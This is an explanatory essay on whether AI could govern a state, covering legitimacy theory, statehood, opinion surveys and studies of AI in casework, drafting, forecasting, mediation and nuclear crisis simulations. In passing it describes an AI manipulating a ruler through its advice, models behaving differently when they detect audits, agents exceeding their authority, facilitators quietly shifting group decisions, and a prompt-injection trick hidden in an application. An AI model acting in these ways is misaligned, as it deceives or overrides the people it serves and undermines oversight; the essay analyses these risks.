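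It also matters who ignores the ten orders. If human officials ignore them because they trust the system more than they trust the ruler, AI is governing with the officials' consent, whether or not the ruler approves, and they could change their minds. If the orders are ignored by AI agents that control the payments and the weapons, no person's cooperation is necessary. Unless the ruler had agreed to this, it would be an AI takeover, even if the flag, constitution and head of state stayed the same.

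The ten orders might never be given. Rost warns that a system far more capable than the people it serves could understand them much better than they understand it. It could then word its advice so that the ruler nearly always agreed, and he might believe for the rest of his life that he ran the country. An outsider could test this only by getting him to order something harmless that the system had advised against, such as a different date for a public holiday.

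### Whether the territory would still be a state

The usual legal definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933. It requires a government but does not specify that humans must run it, since nobody in 1933 had reason to. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states. On a literal reading, a territory ruled by AI could therefore qualify as a state if people lived there and the system could keep an agreement with its neighbours.

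If AI took over an existing country, the state would almost certainly survive in law, because states outlast their governments. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations during the years after 1991 when it had no effective central government, and Kuwait remained a state while Iraq occupied it in 1990. Other countries would probably continue to treat the ousted ministers as the lawful government, even if they were in exile. The AI system would govern the people without representing the state, but its rule would still count as government by AI because the definition depends on who makes the decisions.

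A breakaway territory would find it harder to gain recognition. Rhodesia had a population, borders and a working administration when its white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, but the UN Security Council told states not to recognise it, and none did. A province seized by force by an AI system would probably face at least as much hostility. Lawyers would disagree about whether the province had become a state, since some hold that recognition merely acknowledges that a state exists and others that it helps to create the state.

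The province could count as government by AI whether it was an autonomous region or a state without universal recognition, but it would need residents. If everyone fled and the system ran only mines and data centres, it would control land without governing anyone. If the residents stayed, foreign governments would probably have to talk to the system about food, prisoners and the border, as many did with the Taliban after 2021 without recognising them as the government of Afghanistan.

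## Whether government by AI could be legitimate

People in a country run by an AI system would have to decide whether they had a duty to obey the system or only a good reason to be careful.

The word "legitimate" raises two questions here. One is whether a government has a right to rule, meaning that it may make binding rules and that people generally ought to follow them. The other is whether the people it rules believe it has that right. Abiri writes about the second, which surveys can partly measure because it concerns what people think. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject. That makes it easy to answer one question with evidence about the other.

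A government can win acceptance by controlling the news, even if it has no right to rule, and a fairly elected government can lose acceptance because of a false rumour about the vote count. Good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance or a right to rule. Abiri gives the example of social media, which let far more people publish, though the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules.

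### The argument from better decisions

The best-known argument that could support an AI system's right to rule comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who published it in 1986 without AI in mind. Applied to AI, it has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An authority has a right to direct people if, by following its directives, they act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement.
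2. An AI system could make governmental decisions that help people in this way.
3. An AI system could therefore have a right to govern them.

Raz called the first premise the normal justification thesis. A father who doesn't want to poison his children will do better by following the medicines regulator than by judging cough syrups himself. He doesn't need to understand the chemistry, and his reason for obeying is one he already had. If an AI system judged medicines better than the regulator does, he would seem to have the same reason to follow the system.

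But under the thesis, authority varies by subject and by person. A pharmacologist may know more than the regulator about one drug, so the regulator has less authority over her on that drug. An AI system that was superb at regulating medicines but mediocre at school policy would have authority only over medicines. To justify government by AI, the argument would have to hold separately for the budget, most rules and most discretionary decisions, and for nearly everyone.

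Raz later added that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Few people would let a program choose their spouse, even with proof that the marriages it arranged lasted longer. Much of the disagreement about AI rule is over whether it matters more that a country's laws are correct, as with medicines, or that its people choose them for themselves, as with marriage.

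An AI system that seized a country's traffic lights, payments and courts, and then ran them well, would also be an awkward case for the first premise. People would do better by following its traffic rules than by each driving as they thought best, partly because everyone else would be following those rules. The thesis therefore seems to give the system some authority, although nobody asked it to govern. Defenders can accept this for traffic and deny it for taxes, but many people would say the argument leaves out how the ruler got its power.

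The second premise depends partly on what AI can do and partly on whether people could tell. Rost reads Raz as requiring that people can still check an authority's record by comparing its results with what would otherwise have happened. People do this, roughly, for central banks. A far more capable system might change the economy so much that nobody could estimate what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people use to judge it. Someone would then have to check whether the statistics still measured what people care about, and the system might be the only one able to do that.

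### Sætra's decision box

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) is probably the fullest defence of AI rule by a political theorist. In a technocracy, technical experts hold power, and here the expert is an AI system. Sætra argues that a society should first work out its fundamental values, then carry out whichever policies serve them best. He concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in areas where it is better than people at finding such policies.

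Sætra asks the reader to imagine that a society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People enter goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society should use the box if God made it. He does not extend this view to a box made by a company, because the makers' values and profit motives would influence the results.

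Sætra therefore attaches conditions. People must keep control of the society's values and direction through a democratic process, a human council must supervise the system, and there must be a backup in case it fails or people want to use it less. He mentions that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models that had learned from normal behaviour. The defence is "shallow" partly because it assumes that AI is superior, and he says the paper is void until it is.

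The plan depends on separating values from policies, which is hard to do. Suppose voters choose "safety and prosperity", and the system considers a rule on lorry brakes that would cost 1 billion and save 200 lives, or 5 million per life. The system will adopt the rule only if it values a life at more than 5 million, and the voters haven't said what value it should use. If the system picks the value, it is deciding a question of values. If people have to settle every such number, they will be doing much of the governing themselves.

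Some of Sætra's replies to critics are still strong. Critics object that people need politics in order to flourish, and he answers that most citizens hardly take part now and that a politics confined to basic values might be easier to join. They also object that machines lack morality, and he answers that we would then have to give up automatic brakes too, since they also affect people's lives. This second reply is weaker than it seems, because everyone shares the purpose that a brake serves, while setting a budget involves deciding whose purposes come first.

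Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that every society mixes technocracy with democracy but that we should be wary of going "all out". A University of Oslo page summarises his view that we may need new and stronger defences of human involvement in politics if it really matters to us.

### Software that votes for each citizen

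In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies societies through data, proposed keeping democracy but having software vote on citizens' behalf. This is less drastic than the change he asked about in *When will we replace governments with algorithms?* Each citizen would have a software agent that learned their views from questionnaires and whatever data they chose to share. The agent would vote on every bill in a kind of senate with as many members as the country has citizens. People could check how their agent planned to vote and overrule it.

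Giving each citizen an AI agent that votes on their behalf avoids one of the main complaints about rule by experts, because every citizen still has one vote. The agents could also represent people on hundreds of bills they have no time to read. Mistakes matter less if they affect both sides at the same rate. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and the agents misread 5% of people on each side. The bill still passes, with 51.8% in favour. If the agents misread 5% of supporters and none of the opponents, the bill fails with 49.4%. Nobody would notice the error unless enough people checked how their own agent voted.

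Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, considers a similar idea, in which each person has an AI assistant to help them deal with the algorithms that govern them. He points out that most people couldn't build such an assistant and would have to rely on whoever did. He also draws on chess, where teams of a person and a computer for a time did best when the person deferred to the computer, because strong players were too inclined to second-guess it. If citizens learned to defer in the same way, they would stop checking their assistants.

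Whether Hidalgo's scheme would be government by AI depends on how people used it. A citizen who checks how the agent plans to vote, and often changes it, is still voting. If nearly everyone would have accepted the opposite vote from their agent, the agents are in effect making the decisions, much like a parliament whose members are all supplied by two or three software companies.

### Knowing best and being in charge

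The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. In a 2006 debate in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists understood policy better than most voters, Estlund called inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his example, even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, that wouldn't entitle them to rule everyone else.

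Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable across a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones. He thinks university graduates' claim to expertise fails this test because, even after researchers have controlled for race, class, gender and religion, a reasonable person could suspect that something else about graduates distorts their moral views.

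The same suspicion readily applies to an AI system. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI candidates and parties, describes objectivity and neutrality as central to their appeal. But a few companies choose the training data, and a reasonable citizen could worry about a bias that nobody has yet thought to test for. Even if she were wrong, on Estlund's view superior knowledge alone wouldn't give the system authority over her.

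Caplan replied in two Cato Unbound pieces from 2006. In *The Bossy Majority*, he pointed out that majorities also boss people around, often without knowing better. Economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff, for example, are protecting consumers from that majority. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he wrote that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test looks close to a circular defence of democracy.

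Estlund conceded the first point in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), adding that he never meant to deny that bosses can be legitimate. The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss, because the test seems to favour arrangements that treat everyone's judgement alike. But Caplan's alternative, that whoever knows best may govern, has a serious practical problem because people disagree about who knows best. Both sides in most religious wars, for example, would have claimed the right to govern under that rule.

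Whether government by AI could be legitimate depends largely on the basis of the AI's claim to power. Central bankers have the authority to set interest rates because a legislature gave them that job, and their knowledge of inflation is only the reason they were chosen. An AI system's authority could have the same basis if voters had chosen it, within the legal limits on delegation. Estlund's objection therefore applies to a system that takes power because it governs better, but not to one that a parliament appointed and can dismiss. The objection would apply again once nobody could realistically dismiss the system, because people born later would be living under a ruler they had never been able to refuse.

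### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in and understand public decisions. The term doesn't imply that machines have seized power. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both.

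Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books, but Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so workers can't find anything without directions from the software. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no one can follow the details. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make public decisions just as hard to follow.

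Danaher argues that a state that uses force against someone owes them a chance to scrutinise the factors that led to it, although not every line of the code. In his view, it isn't enough for people to know a program's purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. He gives three reasons why scrutiny is difficult: companies and agencies keep their systems secret, learned models are hard to interpret, and programs build on other programs until no one understands the whole. He doesn't think human review solves the problem either, because the reviewers might not understand the system, and if they did, citizens would depend on a new elite of reviewers.

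Danaher also grants that algorithms can bring large benefits. They may catch more tax evaders, and a well-designed one might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He favours judging a procedure both by its results and by how it treats people, so some loss of understanding could be worth accepting. He therefore warns of a drawback of algocracy without proving that it is always illegitimate.

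Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and judge them by results. Danaher answers that a defect in the present system is no reason to accept a worse version of it. Both have a point, as courts and central banks show. Few citizens could check a central bank's forecasting model or read a long judgment on patents, but other economists and lawyers can, and they often disagree in public. Citizens don't need to understand every decision themselves if they can find someone they trust who does.

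*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as violating a duty that officials owe to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the same sense, so critics need some other ground for their objection. This may be right about the algorithm, but the ministry that runs it still owes people reasons, just as it would if it decided by tossing a coin.

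Danaher worried mainly about data-mining programs that produced a score and no explanation. Language models readily produce reasons, but the danger now is that those reasons don't match how the model reached its answer. Where an agency can't explain each decision, Abiri suggests that it could publish stable principles for what the system will and won't do, send short letters with reasons when much is at stake, and offer a predictable second look. These substitutes could help people accept the decisions, but they support the right to rule only if the second look sometimes changes the result, because a polite letter can also make an arbitrary decision look considered.

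### An equal say and a kind master

Many people value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whatever the quality of its laws. Each person's vote counts the same, and everyone can see that it does. Under government by AI without elections, citizens would be equal only in having no say in policy. Sætra treats this as a partial answer to the objection about equality, since people would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy. But the engineers who update the system and whoever employs them would still have influence over policy, so the rest of the population would be equal to one another but not to them.

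The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. By the same reasoning, people governed by an AI system that treated everyone generously would still be unfree if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

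Even if an AI system has no will of its own, citizens ruled by it would usually depend on the will of whoever controls it. If nobody controls it, some philosophers might argue that it doesn't dominate anyone, because only a being with a will can dominate. A storm, for example, can ruin a farmer without making him anyone's slave. But people ruled by such a system still can't plan their lives with any security.

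Courts and central banks face this objection too. Judges can send people to prison, and voters can't easily remove them. To the extent that these institutions avoid the objection, it is because higher courts can overrule judges and legislatures can change the law. Rost thinks even human institutions with many such checks fall short. Critics of the European Commission, for example, say it has plenty of formal controls but too little real political opposition.

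Officials also restrain one another because they have different views and incentives. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that the American founders relied on this when they separated powers. They assumed that officials would argue, delay and sometimes refuse, and they never had to consider a government without such friction. If one model drafted the laws, enforced them and judged the complaints, all three branches could make the same mistakes.

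A state could use different models for the three jobs, and Rost mentions several systems with different goals as a possible check. But the systems might not disagree when it mattered, because companies train their models on much of the same text, and systems can cooperate in ways that nobody intended, as about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did in July. Human officials are a better safeguard, though they are slower and more expensive.

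### Nobody to punish

A machine can't go to prison, lose its pension or feel ashamed, so it's unclear who would be held responsible for its mistakes. Sætra suggests the producer, or the human council that supervises the system. In its ruling on Diella, the Albanian Constitutional Court similarly held that responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gave the power.

The objection that voters can't remove a machine also applies to judges and central bankers. In most countries nobody can sue a judge for an honest mistake in a ruling, and many judges serve until they retire. If such protections made an institution illegitimate, constitutional courts would be among the least legitimate. Voters could have more control over an AI system than over a judge, because a party could campaign on replacing the model.

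Punishment has several purposes, and government by AI affects them differently. One is to remove a bad decision-maker, which is easy with software if the state has an alternative. Another is to make the next one more careful, which developers could try to achieve through training. A third is to acknowledge that someone wronged the victim, and replacing a model doesn't do this. The Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits got money, but they also saw a cabinet resign, and a software update would probably not have meant as much to them.

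The cabinet could resign over the next model too. But a minister who answers for 200,000 decisions she couldn't have checked is blamed for something she had no power over, the same unfairness that Green found in rules on human oversight. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she did control, such as choosing the system, paying for audits and responding to complaints. That gives her a reason to do those things well, but it also means there might be nobody to blame for an ordinary wrong decision by a system she had chosen and audited carefully.

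### Rulers far more capable than the ruled

Rost argues that participants in all these debates take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can assess a minister's reasons, notice an abuse and judge a record because ministers think much as citizens do. Theorists of government never had to mention this because it had always been true.

To see what happens without it, Rost describes a superintelligent system in the most favourable terms. It has a limited mandate, people may override it, its authority needs regular renewal, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Rost applies six tests to the system: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or stop it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and whether the state could survive the system's failure.

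The system fails four of them for reasons that better technology alone wouldn't remove. Rost thinks better institutions could help with two of these failures, by having independent reviewers enforce the limits of the mandate and by replacing a single system, whose failure would be catastrophic, with several. The failures on legitimacy and domination are harder to fix, because nobody has explained what it would mean to justify a decision to people who could never understand the reasons, or to contest a ruler that outperforms its critics at everything.

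The argument depends on the difference between opaque and incomprehensible systems. A system is opaque if we lack the tools to see how it reasons, which research may fix. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow its reasoning even when they saw all of it. Only incomprehensibility is a permanent problem, and Rost admits that the conclusion would change considerably if the real problem turned out to be opacity.

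A sceptic could object that Rost chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail, since they come from democratic and republican theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results: central banks largely pass the accountability test, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the legitimacy test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a different kind of ruler. Someone who judges governments only by outcomes could still reject the tests. Rost's better reply is that such a person would still need an independent way to know that the outcomes were good.

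Rost sets a high standard by requiring a proposal to pass all six tests, which no existing institution does perfectly. Comparability between the ruler and every citizen also seems to be more than a state needs. Most people can't follow a central bank's reasoning today, but some critics outside the bank can. The special danger of AI rule is that there might be no such critics left.

The tax authority lost its critics when it dismissed its officers, even though no superintelligence was involved. A state could delay the problem by limiting AI's authority to fields where people can check the results directly, which is one of Rost's suggestions.

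### What people say they would accept

Surveys give some idea of whether people would accept government by AI, but they can't show whether AI would have a right to rule. The most famous results come from surveys of Europeans about technology by IE University in Madrid. Headlines presented its 2021 figure as proof that half of Europe wanted to replace its politicians with AI.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
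|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, January 2019 | about 2,500 adults in western Europe | letting AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% somewhat or totally in favour |
| IE University, January 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the US | having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, 2024 | about 3,000 people in ten European countries | AI in particular public tasks | 79% for managing traffic and similar services, 64% against parole decisions |
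| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | what role AI should play in various tasks | about 70% for some role in finding benefit fraud, about 60% for no role in deciding how to govern the country |

The 2019 and 2021 surveys used different questions, so the apparent doubling of support between them may not reflect a change in opinion. The later survey combined AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which is popular by itself. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600, a proposal that didn't involve AI. Four months later, 59% of Italians in the 2021 IE survey supported cutting members and giving their seats to an algorithm. Adding the algorithm may well have made the cut less popular.

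The 2021 question also left open how many seats the algorithm would get. Someone who pictured ten seats out of 600 and someone who pictured 500 could both have said yes. Support varied widely by country, reaching 75% in China and 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons were against. Spaniards may trust algorithms more than Britons do, or they may have been angrier with their politicians that winter.

An experiment could separate support for AI legislators from support for a smaller parliament. A pollster could ask half the sample whether parliament should have fewer members, and the other half whether an algorithm should take the seats removed. The difference in support between the two halves would measure the effect of the AI.

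Pew let people choose a big role, a small role or no role for AI. A small role in governing could mean only summarising reports for a minister, so people who chose it haven't agreed to let AI decide anything. Even with that option, most Americans wanted AI kept out of decisions about how to govern the country. They were much more willing to let it look for fraud, where people can check what it finds. The Europeans who accepted AI for traffic but not for parole made a similar distinction.

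The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks about trust instead in its Global Dialogues, which survey roughly a thousand people at a time across dozens of countries. In 2025, more respondents said they trusted their AI chatbot than said they trusted their elected representatives. This doesn't show that they would accept government by AI, because the chatbot only helps them, while representatives govern them. People may trust a chatbot because it answers their questions politely and has no power to raise their taxes. They might trust their representatives more if those only helped with everyday tasks too. Online samples of this kind probably also contain a larger share of frequent AI users than the population does.

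None of these questions describes government by AI as defined here. A fair question would describe an AI system that sets the budget, writes most laws and decides most cases calling for judgement, and would specify whether voters could still remove it. Support would probably vary a lot depending on whether they could. It might also vary with experience, since people who had lived under such a system for a year would know whether their own permits and pensions had improved.

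But answers from people already living under government by AI would be harder to interpret. Research on procedural fairness, which Abiri draws on, finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority listens to them and explains itself. An AI system could do both for every citizen at any hour. High approval would then not necessarily mean that the system governed well, because people might be responding to how well it explained its decisions.

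## What AI can and cannot yet do of a government's work

The argument that people should obey an AI system because it knows best fails if the system decides badly. Researchers have tested language models on many kinds of government work, but most of the models in the published tests date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better where those did poorly. When models did well, the test was usually much tidier than the work of a government office, so they may do worse in practice.

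### Individual decisions

In 2024 the British Home Office tested two AI tools on asylum cases. One summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searched official information on applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with the summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster, or in about a third less time. This figure comes from 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, which officials logged themselves. A check of sampled decisions found no effect on quality.

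But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial can't show what officials do with a bad one. In a full rollout, either the specialists would keep checking, which would use up some of the time saved, or about one applicant in eleven would have a faulty summary on file. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) stressed that officials can't use the tool to decide a claim. The tool gives no verdict, but a hurried official could read the summary instead of the transcript, and an omission in the summary could then decide the claim.

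Some of the best tests in which a model makes the decision come from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which had swayed the judges slightly. In another experiment, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models made none, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

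Posner doesn't conclude that the models would make better judges. He says that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges. Ignoring sympathy is right when deciding a passport application, but it would be a mistake under a statute that allows exceptions for hardship.

Models did much worse on the entrance exam for Poland's procurement appeals board, whose subject is close to the work Albania promised to Diella. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90. One of them, GPT-4.1, extracted dates and parties with over 97% accuracy, but less than 40% of the models' legal reasoning was correct. The examiners said a draft ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably score higher, but automation bias would lead a busy official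 to sign a draft like that.

Models also struggle with welfare cases. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked homeless households by their need for housing. Their rankings had almost no correlation with the official scores and were no better than those scores at predicting whom caseworkers helped. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through a family's case but couldn't correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

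A model can disagree with a caseworker without being wrong, though. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven models on support for patients with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions on whether the patient should get support, so a model that matched these experts perfectly would be inconsistent too.

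Evidence on discrimination is more reassuring. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect that remained significant after statistical correction. But the models nearly always recognised when an obvious audit was taking place, so they may behave differently in real cases. They also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

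### Drafting laws and policies

Testing how well AI drafts laws is harder, because a statute's faults may appear only after officials and courts have applied it for years. The ordinance ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre shows that a model can draft a law that a council will pass. The US Department of Transportation has estimated how much of a regulation Gemini could write, but the estimate measures only the amount of text, and the small part Gemini couldn't write could include every hard choice.

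A drafter also has to predict how people will read a phrase. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites data on how models and people judge the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The answers of three leading 2025 models differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, and a typical individual's differed by 21 to 23. A model is about as good a guide to common usage as one person picked at random. A town could ask a model how it reads "unreasonable disturbance" before passing a rule, but it would learn more by asking a hundred residents.

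### Forecasting

Of the kinds of work considered here, AI has improved fastest at predicting events. In February 2026 people were still ahead, and Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Earlier that summer, Metaculus users had put the chance of such a win at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

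One cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. A large and lasting AI lead would refute their prediction, but AI merely matching trained people would not.

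Governments have begun to buy these forecasts. Mantic, a British company, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But a minister usually wants to know what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and such conditional forecasts are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when tested about a year ago by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts there think the systems have improved but are still behind the top superforecasters.

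Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Governments often extend unemployment benefits during recessions, so a forecaster could rightly predict high unemployment if benefits are extended, even though the extension didn't cause it. To isolate the policy's effect, the forecaster has to hold other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast one by one but feasible for software. The institute is testing how well AI isolates such effects in a strategy game, because researchers can replay a game with one change and see what difference it makes.

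Long-range forecasts remain largely untested, since nobody wants to wait fifty years for the score. A pension reform depends on exactly such forecasts.

### Mediation between groups

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for statements that people with opposing views can accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members vote on the winning statements and write criticisms, which the system uses to write a revised draft.

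The experiment included 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided than they began. The simulated election contributed more to this success than the drafting did. After the round of criticism, however, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight, which some people would call fair and others would call a distortion.

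Later experiments with AI in live discussions have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide real money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly improve agreement. Participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it included everyone, but by the researchers' measures participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened.

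The two sets of results may not conflict, because writing a joint statement differs from steering a five-minute chat, and Parisi and colleagues mostly used a small, fast model. But *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern in other live studies. A shift of 5.5 percentage points in a state budget of 100 billion would move 5.5 billion, and the people deciding might feel they had made the choice themselves.

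*Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back, which limits how many take part. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them, much as Hidalgo's software agents would vote for them. This would save people time, but they would no longer hear one another, and hearing the other side is part of what changes minds.

### Decisions in a crisis

The most alarming results come from the simulated wars in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

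GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its two all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one, although the moves GPT-5.2 had chosen were already drastic.

Models give much less aggressive answers to single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and no model chose to use them in more than 1.9%.

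Some of the gap comes from repetition. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a quarter of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. The rest probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent, a score and sometimes a deadline. Only models played, so the games can't show whether people under the same rules would have been more careful.

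The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. The students weren't necessarily right, but the drop suggests an AI adviser that seems sensible early in a crisis could be much less predictable later.

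### From passing a test to running an office

METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models precisely.

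An office could hardly use a system that fails half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. In METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the horizon was nearly five hours at 50% reliability but only about half an hour at 80%. Even 80% is low for a government. If failures are independent, an agent that has to complete ten of these half-hour tasks in a row will get all ten right about 11% of the time.

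METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks that a program can score. In these and nearly all other tests, somebody else has chosen the question, collected the facts and fixed the possible answers. A government has to notice that a rule harms people nobody thought of, decide which of fifty problems to deal with first, and stop at the limit of its authority, which OpenAI's agents failed to do in July. A model could do well on every test in this section and still be bad at those things.

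### A 1% error rate

Suppose AI makes ten million decisions a year, one for each resident of the invented state, and gets 99% of them right. It would be more accurate than many human offices, but it would still make 100,000 wrong decisions a year. How much harm those decisions do depends on who receives them.

If the errors are random, almost everyone affected one year will be treated correctly the next. But if every copy of the model has the same flaw, such as misreading the payslips of people with irregular hours, the errors will affect the same 100,000 people every year.

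| After five years | Random errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People wronged at least once | about 490,000 | 100,000 |
| People wronged every year | almost certainly none | 100,000 |

The total number of errors is the same, but they do more harm, because someone who loses a benefit for five years instead of once can lose their home. Appealing to another copy of the model wouldn't help. A different company's model might not help either, because *Generative Gap Filling* found that models from different families agree with one another on legal questions much more than people do.

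Officials can share a flaw too, as everyone who applied the Robodebt formula did. Once engineers find a shared flaw in an AI system, they can correct all 100,000 cases at once, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes years. But a random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about ten errors, which might be too few to reveal the flaw.

### Obstacles that a better model would still face

People who want something from a government write much of what it reads. The café owner could hide a line in white type on his plan, telling the model to allow tables until midnight. A well-built system might catch this trick, which is called prompt injection. He could also run the same model at home and rewrite his application a thousand times until the model approved it, which he could never do with an official. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses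 a related danger, that skilful argument could sway a model acting as a judge. A more capable model would be harder to fool, but applicants would also have better models to help them.

Optimists can reply that officials also fall for forged documents and persuasive liars. A government can test its own system with thousands of attacks before using it, and one repair then protects every office. It can also take facts from sources the applicant doesn't control, as Universal Credit does with employers' reports of earnings. This works well for income, but not for facts that no register records, such as whether a café disturbs its neighbours.

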